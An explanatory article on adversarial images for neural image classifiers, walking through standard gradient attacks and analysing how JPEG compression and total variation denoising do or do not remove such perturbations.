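# JPEG compression and total variation minimisation as defences against adversarial images

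## Adversarial images and the idea of cleaning the input

JPEG compression and total variation minimisation both simplify digital images. JPEG, the common file format for photographs, saves space by rounding off fine detail. Total variation minimisation rebuilds an image so that neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible while the whole stays close to the original. Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups tried these methods as defences for image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a label such as "panda" or "stop sign" to a picture. An attacker can compute a change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes such a network give a wrong label. The defence cleans every image before the network classifies it, in the hope that the harmful change lies in detail that the cleaning removes.

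### Small changes and wrong labels

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave these altered images the name "adversarial examples". Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and f(x) the label that the classifier f assigns to it. If f(x) is correct, then x′ is an adversarial version of x when

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here d is a measure of distance and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The difference x′ − x is the adversarial perturbation. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label counts as success.

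Two distances are in common use. The L∞ distance, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, is the largest change to any pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a budget within which each pixel may change, with no limit on how many pixels do. The L2, or Euclidean, distance, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², combines the changes over the whole image. The two can rank perturbations in opposite order. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Raising all of them by one grey level out of 255 gives an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of about 388, while switching a single value from 0 to 255 gives 255 on both measures.

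Neither distance is a good measure of how visible a perturbation is to people. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) includes two adversarial images, each with a largest change of 16 grey levels. The perturbation is invisible in a photograph of a koala but obvious in one of the Alps, even though the Alpine perturbation has the smaller Euclidean length.

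Scales differ between papers too. Many authors use pixel values from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.031 means about 8 grey levels. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) divide the Euclidean length of the perturbation by that of the image, so 0.06 means the perturbation is 6% as long as the image.

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Their network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change of roughly one grey level per pixel. Papers still reprint the picture, including *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

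Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the effect by simple addition. Suppose that part of a network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results, and that the weights have average size m. An attacker who raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε shifts the sum by ε·m·n. Even negligible changes can add up to a significant shift across 150,528 inputs. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, so most of it cancels. Szegedy and his colleagues had already compared the two on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 caused every digit to be misclassified, whereas 51% were still classified correctly under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made them hardly readable. An adversarial perturbation therefore works because of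 its pattern rather than its size, which is one reason to think that disturbing the pattern might be enough to stop it working.

### Five ways to compute a perturbation

The attacks relevant to these defences all use the gradient of the network's loss. The loss J(x, y) grows as the network's output for an image x moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient ∇J gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss and how fast the loss rises.

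The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced with the panda, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ε. Carlini and Wagner stress that its designers wanted speed, not the smallest perturbation.

Iterative FGSM takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the version of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, the update is

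x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇J(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y))),

where Clip brings back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. They set the step α to one grey level and took 20 steps for a budget of 16. Guo and colleagues use the same name for a variant in which ε is the size of each of ten steps and no clip enforces a total, so their ε is not comparable with Kurakin's.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalises this procedure. After each step, the attacker replaces the image with the nearest one within the budget, which is called projection. When the budget limits the largest pixel change, projection is the same as clipping. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also start from a random point within the budget and repeat the attack from many such points. Because the runs reached very similar losses, the researchers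 conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became a standard test.

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, works by geometry. Take a classifier with two labels that computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and decides by its sign. The decision boundary, where the label switches, is the flat surface s(x) = 0, and the shortest way to it from x is

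r = −(s(x) / ‖w‖²) · w.

DeepFool approximates a neural network's curved decision boundary with a flat one near the current image, moves the image to that flat boundary, and repeats until the label changes. When there are more than two labels, it moves towards the nearest boundary each time. Finally, it enlarges the total change to the image by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary.

The Carlini–Wagner attack treats the search as a single minimisation. Let m(x′) be the network's raw score for the original label minus its highest score for any other label, so that m is negative once the label has changed. The untargeted version of the attack minimises

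‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(m(x′), −κ).

The constant c balances the size of the perturbation against the success of the attack, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works. The margin κ sets how far past the boundary the image must go. When κ = 0, the image may stop just past the boundary. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), using raw scores instead of the usual loss makes the minimisation easier and helps the attack find smaller perturbations than earlier attacks did.

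DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, while FGSM uses the full perturbation size ε even when a smaller one would work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors compared DeepFool with FGSM on GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM at the smallest ε that made the network misclassify 90% of the images.

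This difference matters for judging a defence because an image that has only just crossed the boundary may go back after almost any disturbance, so its recovery is weak evidence for the particular cleaning method. Guo and colleagues multiplied Carlini–Wagner perturbations by a factor of at least 1 to obtain stronger attacks. In *Shield*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) declined to do this because, they argued, it violates what the attack optimises. The two groups' Carlini–Wagner results therefore concern perturbations of different strength.

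### The appeal of cleaning the input

An input transformation is a function g that alters an image x before the classifier f receives it, so the system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). The designer wants g(x) to stay close to x for ordinary images, and f(g(x′)) to equal f(x) when x′ is an adversarial version of x.

In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) made the practical case for JPEG as a defence. It requires no knowledge of the network or the attack, works in front of any classifier and alongside any other defence, and uses software already included in most operating systems. The main alternative at the time was to alter the classifier itself, for example by training it on adversarial images, which is called adversarial training. Guo and colleagues objected that defences that alter the classifier rest on strong assumptions about the attacker, such as which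 distance the attack minimises, and that an attacker can choose an attack that violates them.

Cleaning the input proved somewhat less appealing than it first seemed. JPEG compression is fast, and Intel sells processors with dedicated hardware for it, but the *Shield* paper describes total variation methods as so computationally intensive that their use in real-time systems is doubtful. Das's group and Guo's also went on to change the classifier itself, retraining networks on transformed images because cleaning leaves traces that cause errors in a network trained on ordinary pictures.

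### What the attacker knows

The worth of such a defence depends on what the attacker knows about it, and three cases cover most of the literature.

- An *unaware attacker* knows the classifier's weights but does not know that a transformation stands in front of it.
- A *transfer attacker* computes the perturbation on a different network from the one defended, such as the version before retraining. This can work because adversarial images often carry over: Szegedy and his colleagues found that many images computed against one network also misled others, including some trained on different data.
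- An *adaptive attacker* knows both the classifier and the transformation, though not the random numbers that a randomised transformation draws when it runs.

The papers use the terms "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" differently. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) applies them only to the attacker's knowledge of the classifier and rates knowledge of the defence separately, as zero, limited or perfect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already used that second scale. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses "black-box" for an attacker whom Guo and colleagues would call "gray-box". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reserves "white-box" for attackers who know both the network and the defence.

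| Work | Its label | What the attacker has | Type of attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | gray-box | the network's weights, no knowledge of the transformation | unaware |
| Guo and colleagues | black-box | the network before retraining | transfer |
| Das and colleagues (*Shield*) | gray-box | the network's weights, no knowledge of the defence | unaware |
| *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* | black-box | the undefended network, no knowledge of the defence | unaware |
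| Cornelius and colleagues | gray-box | the transformation and its settings, but only some or none of the weights | adaptive, with incomplete knowledge |
| Athalye and colleagues | white-box | the weights and the transformation, not the random numbers | adaptive |

Within one paper, Guo and colleagues introduce an experiment as "gray-box" but call it "white-box" when they discuss the results, although the attacker never learns of the transformation. A reader who matches accuracy figures by label alone can easily compare an attacker who does not know about the defence with one who adapts to it.

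### From mid-2016 to early 2018

Work on JPEG and adversarial images began as a side question in July 2016, when Kurakin and his co-authors were studying whether adversarial images survive printing and photographing. They included JPEG among the artificial transformations they ran for comparison. In August, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) focused on JPEG and tested it at a single quality setting. Carlini and Wagner released their attack the same month.

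In April 2017, *Feature Squeezing* described a related transformation that reduces the number of grey levels in an image. In May, Das and his colleagues varied the strength of JPEG compression and introduced retraining on compressed images, which they called "vaccination". The paper by Mądry's group on PGD appeared in June. In November, Guo and colleagues proposed total variation minimisation and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean photographs. Shin and Song presented a workshop paper on JPEG and adversarial images in December. In February 2018, Das's group published SHIELD, a defence that combines several retrained networks with randomised JPEG compression. The same month, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published attacks on recent defences, including that of Guo and colleagues.

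### The argument in four premises

The reasons given for cleaning the input are worded differently in different papers, but they come down to four premises. All four must hold for the method to protect a classifier against someone determined to defeat it.

1. *The perturbation lies mostly in components of the image that the transformation discards.* For JPEG, the *Shield* paper reasons that attacks do nothing to preserve an image's natural mix of coarse and fine detail and so tend to add fine detail, which compression suppresses. Dziugaite and her co-authors put it geometrically: a perturbation probably pushes the image out of the set of images that JPEG produces, and recompression may bring it back. Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation to remove perturbations because these "tend to be small and localized". The second adjective is a poor fit for FGSM, which alters nearly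 every pixel.

2. *The transformation keeps what the classifier needs.* JPEG drops what human viewers do not miss, and the hope is that a network will not miss it either. Adversarial images themselves give some reason for doubt. As Dziugaite and her co-authors point out, they show that networks rely on properties of images other than those people use, and some of these may be in the discarded part. Retraining on transformed images is an attempt to make this premise true where it does not hold by itself.

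3. *Once the transformation has reduced the perturbation, the right answer returns.* Cleaning rarely restores the original exactly, and what remains of the perturbation must be too weak to keep the image on the wrong side of the boundary. That is a modest demand after DeepFool, which stops just past the boundary, and a much harder one after PGD, which keeps raising the loss for as long as the budget lets it. The right answer can also return for a reason unconnected with fine detail, if the perturbation was so delicate that any processing would have spoiled it. A recovery in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation lay where the defenders supposed.

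4. *All this still holds when the attacker knows of the transformation.* Guo and colleagues named effectiveness against informed attackers as one of their aims, and invoked Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. They relied on transformations that are random and hard to differentiate, so that an attacker could not easily compute a gradient through them. Yet their experiments assumed attackers who did not know of the transformation, and they left attacks designed against it to future work. The gap is serious because the other premises concern only the perturbations that existing attacks happen to produce. An adaptive attacker can search for a different perturbation within the same budget, made of components that the transformation keeps.

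## How JPEG compression discards fine detail

JPEG loses information when the encoder averages the colour values of neighbouring pixels, and again when it rounds the 64 numbers that describe each small square of the image. The other steps mostly rearrange the data so that the rounding causes little visible loss of quality. When JPEG serves as a defence, g(x) compresses the image and immediately decompresses it, so the classifier receives ordinary pixels.

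### From pixels to coefficients

A digital image normally stores an amount of red (R), green (G) and blue (B) for each pixel. The encoder first converts these into one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr. In *JPEG File Interchange Format*, the specification that most JPEG software follows, brightness is a weighted sum in which green counts most:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

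The specification's formulas for the two colour values simplify to scaled differences between blue or red and that brightness, with 128 as the neutral point:

Cb = 128 + 0.564 (B − Y)

Cr = 128 + 0.713 (R − Y)

Shin and Song explain in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* that people see finer detail in brightness than in colour, so the encoder can store colour more coarsely. It replaces each 2×2 group of Cb values with their average and does the same for Cr. This discards three quarters of the colour values, whatever the quality setting.

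A colour perturbation that alternates from one pixel to the next therefore cancels out completely. Attacks change red, green and blue values, and much of that change can be in colour even if the attack wasn't designed that way. Raising red and blue by one grey level and lowering green by one changes Y by only 0.17, but Cb by 0.66 and Cr by 0.84.

Das and colleagues suggested in 2017 that DeepFool changes colour more than brightness. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, DeepFool's success rate fell most steeply when they applied JPEG at quality 100, which hardly rounds but still averages the colours. However, DeepFool also stops just past the decision boundary, so the slight rounding at quality 100 may explain the drop equally well.

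Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, which centres the range on zero. After the averaging, one colour block covers 16×16 pixels of the original image. The encoder then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the block f(x, y) as 64 coefficients:

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

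Both sums run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 for every other index. Each coefficient measures how much of one wave pattern the block contains. The index u is the number of half-waves from left to right, and v is the number from top to bottom. F(0, 0) is eight times the block's average value. F(7, 7) belongs to the finest pattern, which changes sign at almost every pixel.

The DCT itself loses no information, because the inverse formula recovers the block exactly. It also preserves Euclidean length, so the squares of the 64 coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the 64 pixel values. A perturbation therefore has the same Euclidean length before and after the DCT.

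### Rounding and the quality factor

The encoder now divides each coefficient by a step size Q(u, v) and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same step size, which gives

F′(u, v) = Q(u, v) · round(F(u, v) / Q(u, v)).

Quantisation rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of its step size, so any coefficient with a magnitude below half its step becomes zero. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which hinders gradient-based attacks until the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation.

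ITU's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992), the JPEG standard, includes this example table of step sizes for brightness:

| | u = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **v = 0** | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| **1** | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| **2** | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| **3** | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
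| **4** | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| **5** | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| **6** | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| **7** | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

The steps generally grow towards the lower right, where the fine patterns are, although the largest, 121, is not in the corner. They come from experiments on how strong a pattern must be before people notice it. The matching table for colour is coarser, with a step of 99 for 51 of its 64 coefficients. ITU presents both tables as examples that may not suit every application, and adds that halving the steps usually gives an image almost indistinguishable from the original.

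The familiar quality factor is a software convention for scaling these tables. Lane (1998), in *jcparam.c*, part of the Independent JPEG Group's free JPEG software, converts a quality factor k into a percentage s:

s = 5000/k if k is below 50, and s = 200 − 2k otherwise.

The program multiplies every entry in the table by s per cent, rounds to a whole number and raises any result below 1 to 1. Quality 50 leaves the table unchanged, quality 75 halves its entries, and quality 100 sets them all to 1. The default is 75, which is also the only setting Dziugaite and her co-authors tested.

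After quantisation, the encoder packs the whole numbers into a file using a lossless method, which doesn't affect the defence. The decoder cannot restore what the rounding removed. It unpacks the numbers, multiplies them by their quantisation steps, inverts the DCT and adds 128. It then clips the values to the range 0 to 255, enlarges the colour channels to full size and converts the result back to red, green and blue.

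### Three perturbations of one grey level

A small calculation shows how unevenly this treats perturbations. We start with a uniform mid-grey block of brightness 128, so all its coefficients are zero. We then add one of three patterns, each with an amplitude of one grey level, and compress the block at quality 75.

| Pattern added | Main coefficient | Step | Coefficient after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
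| Uniform shift of +1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Half-cosine from left to right | 5.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Checkerboard of +1 and −1 | 6.6 | 50 | 0 |

For the checkerboard, the two sums in the DCT formula separate, and each equals 1/sin(π/16), or about 5.13. The finest coefficient is therefore 5.13²/4, or about 6.6, and it accounts for two thirds of the pattern's squared length. The rest is spread over 15 other coefficients, the largest of which is 2.3. All 16 coefficients round to zero, so the checkerboard is removed completely, while the uniform shift is preserved exactly and the half-cosine becomes slightly stronger.

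The checkerboard and the uniform shift are the same size by both distance measures that attacks use. Each changes every pixel by one level and has a Euclidean length of 8 within the block. A perturbation budget alone therefore does not determine whether a perturbation survives JPEG.

The amplitude matters too. In the same grey block, each pattern begins to survive at roughly these amplitudes, in grey levels:

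| Quality factor | Uniform shift | Half-cosine | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 19 |

With a budget of 8 grey levels, an attacker can make either smooth pattern survive at all four settings. The checkerboard only just survives at quality 50 and is removed at quality 20. Lowering the quality further to remove the smooth patterns soon damages the picture. At quality 20 the step for the block average is already 40, so JPEG stores each block's average brightness only to the nearest five grey levels. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also notes that quantisation weakens the high-frequency part of a perturbation, but that steps coarse enough to remove the rest degrade the image so much that the original label becomes hard to recover.

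A fine pattern that survives compression can come out stronger than it was in the original image. A checkerboard with an amplitude of 4 has a finest coefficient of 26.3, just over half the step of 50, so it rounds up to 50. After decoding, the pixels in the middle of the block differ from grey by about 12 levels instead of 4.

### Why the result depends on the image

Real blocks are rarely empty, and their own coefficients affect what happens to the perturbation. *Feature Distillation* makes the useful observation that the DCT is linear: *Feature Distillation* (2018) writes the coefficients of an attacked block as those of the image plus those of the perturbation. If the image contributes c and the perturbation d, with a step of q, then JPEG changes the coefficient by

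q · [round((c + d)/q) − round(c/q)]

relative to the compressed clean image. The rounding applies to the sum, so no formula in d alone can predict the outcome.

Suppose the image already has a coefficient of 24 in the finest pattern, where the step is 50. Without the attack, 24/50 rounds to 0. The one-level checkerboard raises the coefficient to 30.6, and 30.6/50 rounds to 1, so the decoder returns 50 and a change of 6.6 becomes a change of 50. If the coefficient had been 10 or 40, the same perturbation would not have changed the decoded value, because the coefficient would have rounded to the same multiple of 50 with or without it.

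If c is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of the step, 50, a change of 6.6 alters the rounded value in about 13% of cases. In those cases the output moves by 50 in the attacker's direction, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. In the other 87% it does not move. The average change is therefore 0.132 × 50 = 6.6, the same as before rounding, so under this assumption JPEG does not weaken the perturbation on average. It replaces many small changes with a few large ones. If adversarial images work because small shifts add up, as Goodfellow and his co-authors argued, a few large shifts could work just as well for the attacker.

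JPEG removes fine perturbations from many photographs because most of their fine-detail coefficients still round to zero after a small change. Brightness usually varies slowly from pixel to pixel, which keeps these coefficients near zero. A smooth block with brightness values between 139 and 163 may keep as few as six non-zero coefficients out of 64 at quality 50. Grass, fur and gravel have larger fine-detail coefficients, so a perturbation there is more likely to survive or grow.

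Recent average measurements are consistent with this pattern. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which presents a method for protecting personal photographs from deepfake generators, reports what share of each coefficient's size remains after compression. The block average kept about 95% or more at qualities 50, 75 and 90, and the other low-frequency coefficients kept roughly 80 to 90%. The highest frequencies kept only 15 to 20% at quality 50. Quantisation sets some fine coefficients to zero and rounds others up, so this last figure describes only their average.

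JPEG therefore applies 64 thresholds to each block, and their effect depends on the picture. A plain low-pass filter, such as a blur, instead weakens each high frequency by a fixed factor. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the blur of x + δ is the blur of x plus the blur of δ. A perturbation δ leaves the same remainder in every image, and doubling δ doubles that remainder. Averaging each 2×2 group of brightness values would erase a checkerboard of any amplitude, whereas JPEG at quality 75 lets through a checkerboard with an amplitude of about 4 levels or more.

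Blurring weakens the image's own edges along with the perturbation. JPEG largely preserves those edges, because a strong edge produces high-frequency coefficients well above the thresholds below which JPEG rounds them to zero. Das and colleagues called JPEG's effect "selective blurring", which is accurate if "selective" refers to the strength of the detail as well as its frequency.

Bit-depth reduction, the transformation from *Feature Squeezing*, rounds values as JPEG does, but it rounds the pixel values themselves. Reducing 256 grey levels to 8 leaves allowed values about 36 levels apart, so a change of one level usually vanishes but occasionally becomes a jump of about 36. The method applies the same thresholds to each pixel separately, so it does not distinguish smooth patterns from fine ones. JPEG uses larger rounding steps for fine patterns, which connects it to the idea that adversarial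 perturbations consist of fine detail.

### Two reasons for expecting it to work

Adversarial noise is often invisible to people, but that does not mean JPEG will discard it. Das and colleagues argued that JPEG should be good at discarding this noise because it selectively discards information that people do not notice. However, JPEG discards only some of that information. At quality 75, for example, it exactly reproduces a uniform shift of one grey level, which is invisible. Its step sizes reflect how easily a viewer notices each pattern, which need not match how strongly a network reacts to it.

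*Shield*, a later paper by Das and colleagues, claims that attacks tend to add fine detail. This is easier to test than an argument based on perturbations being invisible, because anyone can compute a perturbation's spectrum.

Dziugaite and colleagues started from the fact that most collections used to train image classifiers consist of JPEG files. Training constrains a network's behaviour on images like those in the collection but leaves it almost free on others, so they supposed that adversarial images are unlike the training images. Nobody knows how to move an arbitrary image to the nearest natural one, but the natural images in these collections all belong to a larger set, the images that JPEG can produce, which the researchers call the "JPG subspace". Compression moves any image into that set, which undoes the perturbation if the perturbation points roughly at right angles to the set.

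Dziugaite and colleagues put "project" in quotation marks, and JPEG compression does differ from projection onto a true subspace. A subspace is flat and continuous, like a plane in a room, and projecting onto it removes everything at right angles to it, however large. The images that JPEG can produce with a fixed quantisation table form a grid of separate points, one for each combination of whole-number coefficients. If we ignore the final rounding of pixels, compression moves each brightness block to the nearest grid point. It therefore reverses a small enough step away from a grid point in any direction, but a large enough step leads to a different grid point. This fits their finding that compression often reversed small perturbations but not larger ones, since a projection that removed the small ones would have removed the larger ones too.

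The defence works best when the clean image lies exactly on the grid. Every coefficient is then a multiple of its step, so none sits near a rounding boundary, as 24 does at a step of 50. JPEG therefore removes any perturbation whose coefficients are all smaller than half a step.

Dziugaite and colleagues rescaled each photograph so that its shorter side measured 256 pixels and cropped it to 221 by 221 before attacking it. Rescaling changes the pixel values and shifts the old block boundaries, so the clean images no longer lay on their original JPEG grid. Compressing these unattacked images somewhat lowered the network's average confidence in its top prediction, whereas compression would have left an image already on the grid almost unchanged.

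No single quality factor restores every photograph in a large collection, because the photographs have passed through different tables at different settings. Allowing every setting makes the set too large to be useful, because at quality 100 all the steps are 1 and almost any brightness pattern lies within a fraction of a grey level per pixel of some grid point. The set also includes images with no recognisable content, since random whole numbers decode to a valid JPEG image. An adversarial image saved as a JPEG file belongs to the set too, and it may still fool the network.

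The two reasons can be hard to separate in the literature because the 2017 paper by Das and colleagues contains a version of both. They supposed that JPEG produces images resembling natural ones because it takes account of human vision, and that compressing an attacked image would return it to this set of images. They added that the sets produced at different quality factors are probably similar but not quite aligned, which was part of their case for retraining networks on compressed images.

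Two explanations for why JPEG compression defends against adversarial images lead to different predictions. If it works by discarding detail that people cannot see, it should help any classifier, including one trained on photographs that were never compressed, and the choice of quantisation step sizes should matter a great deal. If it works by making images more like those the network was trained on, the training images should matter most. A quantisation table unrelated to human vision would then work equally well, provided the training images had been compressed with it.

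Dziugaite and colleagues also considered whether adversarial images are so fragile that almost any processing spoils them, but rejected this explanation based on their own results and Kurakin's. They left open whether adversarial perturbations are at right angles to the space of JPEG images, and suggested computing the DCT of adversarial images to find out.

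## How total variation minimisation rebuilds an image

What total variation minimisation removes depends on how tall a feature is, how wide it is and what lies beside it. Unlike JPEG, it doesn't use blocks or a fixed list of patterns.

### Total variation and the denoising problem

The total variation of a row of pixels u₁, …, uₙ is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours:

TV(u) = Σ |uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ|.

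Each pixel differs from its horizontal neighbour by h and from its vertical neighbour by v. Total variation is usually defined as the sum of √(h² + v²) over all pixels. A simpler definition sums |h| + |v|, which gives a diagonal edge a higher total than a vertical edge of the same length.

Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi proposed total variation as a tool for removing noise in 1992. Given a noisy image f, their method returns the image u that minimises

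½ Σ (uᵢ − fᵢ)² + λ · TV(u).

The first term keeps u close to f, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises variation, so a larger λ gives a flatter image. *Restoration of images corrupted with Gaussian noise* uses this form. *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman* (Getreuer, 2012) puts λ on the first term instead, so a larger λ there means less smoothing.

Both texts derive the formula by assuming that each pixel has received independent Gaussian noise and that images with low total variation are more likely than others. Under these assumptions, the image that minimises the formula is the most probable original. Getreuer adds that the assumed noise should match the actual noise for good results. Adversarial perturbations fit this model badly, because the attacker chooses all the pixel changes together. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect the method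 to remove them.

Total variation suits pictures because it penalises oscillation but tolerates sharp edges. A rise from 0 to 10 adds 10 to the sum, whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 1. If the formula used squared differences, the single jump would add 100 and the ten steps only 10, so the minimisation would turn edges into ramps. Every reversal also adds to the total variation, so a row that goes up by 1 and down by 1 fifty times adds 100, although it ends where it began.

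### An example with eight pixels

Take a row of four pixels at 0 followed by four at 10, and set λ = 1. If the output has the value a on the first plateau and b on the second, the formula becomes

2a² + 2(10 − b)² + (b − a).

Its minimum is at a = 0.25 and b = 9.75. The edge stays sharp and in place but loses 5% of its height.

If a perturbation alternately adds +1 and −1 to the pixels, the squared-error term on the first plateau changes from 2a² to 2a² + 2, and the added constant does not move the minimum. Following the oscillation would increase the total variation term by more than it would reduce the squared-error term, so the output is again 0.25 four times and then 9.75 four times, with the perturbation completely removed. If the perturbation instead adds +1 to the whole first plateau, the output there is 1.25, so the perturbation remains in full.

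The table compares these results with a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, repeating the end pixels where a neighbour is missing.

| Input | Total variation minimisation | Three-pixel blur |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.25 four times, 9.75 four times | 0, 0, 0, 3.3, 6.7, 10, 10, 10 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, 11, 9, 11, 9 | 0.25 four times, 9.75 four times | 0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 3.7, 6.3, 10.3, 9.7, 9.7 |
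| 1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1.25 four times, 9.75 four times | 1, 1, 1, 4, 7, 10, 10, 10 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1, 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 9, 10, 10, 10 | −0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 3, 7, 9.7, 10.3, 10.3 |

The blur spreads the edge over several pixels and still leaves a third of the oscillation. Neither method touches the uniform shift.

The last row contains the same oscillation with its signs reversed, and this time total variation minimisation does not remove all of it. The pixel just before the edge now has the value 1 and the pixel just after it has the value 9. Both values lie between 0 and 10, so keeping them adds nothing to the total variation. A perturbation that softens an existing edge therefore does not increase the total variation, while the same perturbation on a flat background does. As with JPEG, how much of a perturbation the defence removes depends on the original image.

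Whether a bump survives depends on both its height and its width. On a long flat row, a bump m pixels wide shrinks by 2λ/m levels. With λ = 1, a single raised pixel loses 2 levels and a bump eight pixels wide loses a quarter of a level. A square patch of s by s pixels on a large flat background loses 4λ/s levels if we count horizontal and vertical differences separately. With λ = 1, a lone pixel then loses 4 levels, so it disappears if it stood out by 4 or less. A 16-by-16 patch that stands out by one level keeps three quarters of its height.

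Total variation minimisation has one clear advantage over JPEG, whose rounding can enlarge a perturbation. The Rudin–Osher–Fatemi problem has a unique solution, and the outputs for two inputs are never further apart in Euclidean distance than the inputs themselves. Denoising therefore cannot increase a perturbation's Euclidean length, although it may not remove the perturbation.

The method also flattens natural texture, such as the grain of cloth, because it cannot distinguish alternating values in the original picture from those an attacker added.

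### Recovering a signal from few measurements

Guo and colleagues describe their defence as a compressed sensing approach. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has values, assuming the signal is simple in some known sense.

In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) began with an experiment on a standard medical-imaging test image made up of flat regions. An image's Fourier coefficients each measure how much of one wave pattern it contains. They kept only the coefficients along 22 lines through the centre of the frequency plane, with 512 samples on each line. Setting the missing coefficients to zero produced severe artefacts. Choosing the image with the lowest total variation among those that matched the known coefficients reproduced the original exactly.

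Their main theorem explains this for a simpler case. A signal has N values, of which only a few are non-zero, and nobody knows in advance which ones. We measure each of its N Fourier coefficients with probability τ, so about τN of them in all. Among the signals that match the measurements, we choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the number of non-zero values is at most

α · τN / log N,

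where α is a constant, this choice is the original signal with probability close to 1. The same result holds for signals with few jumps, if we count the jumps and minimise total variation instead.

The proven constant covers far fewer non-zero values than the researchers could recover in experiments. For 1,024 values and half the frequencies, with a failure probability of order 1/N, the theorem covers only one non-zero value. In the experiments, recovery succeeded more than 90% of the time with up to an eighth as many non-zero values as measurements, which would be 64 in this example.

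The random choice of frequencies is essential. For example, if a signal of 1,024 values is zero except for 32 equal spikes spaced 32 positions apart, its Fourier transform is also 32 evenly spaced spikes. Measuring only the other 992 frequencies would give all zeros, and the reconstructed signal would be empty. A random selection of frequencies is very unlikely to miss all 32 spikes.

The theorem guarantees exact recovery because it assumes exact measurements. In *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) allowed the measurements to contain an error of Euclidean length at most ε. They required the reconstruction to match the measurements only to within ε, and proved that its distance from the original is at most C · ε. In their examples, C is about 8.8 or 10.5, depending on how well the measurements keep different sparse signals apart.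 The bound holds for any error of that length, including one chosen by an opponent.

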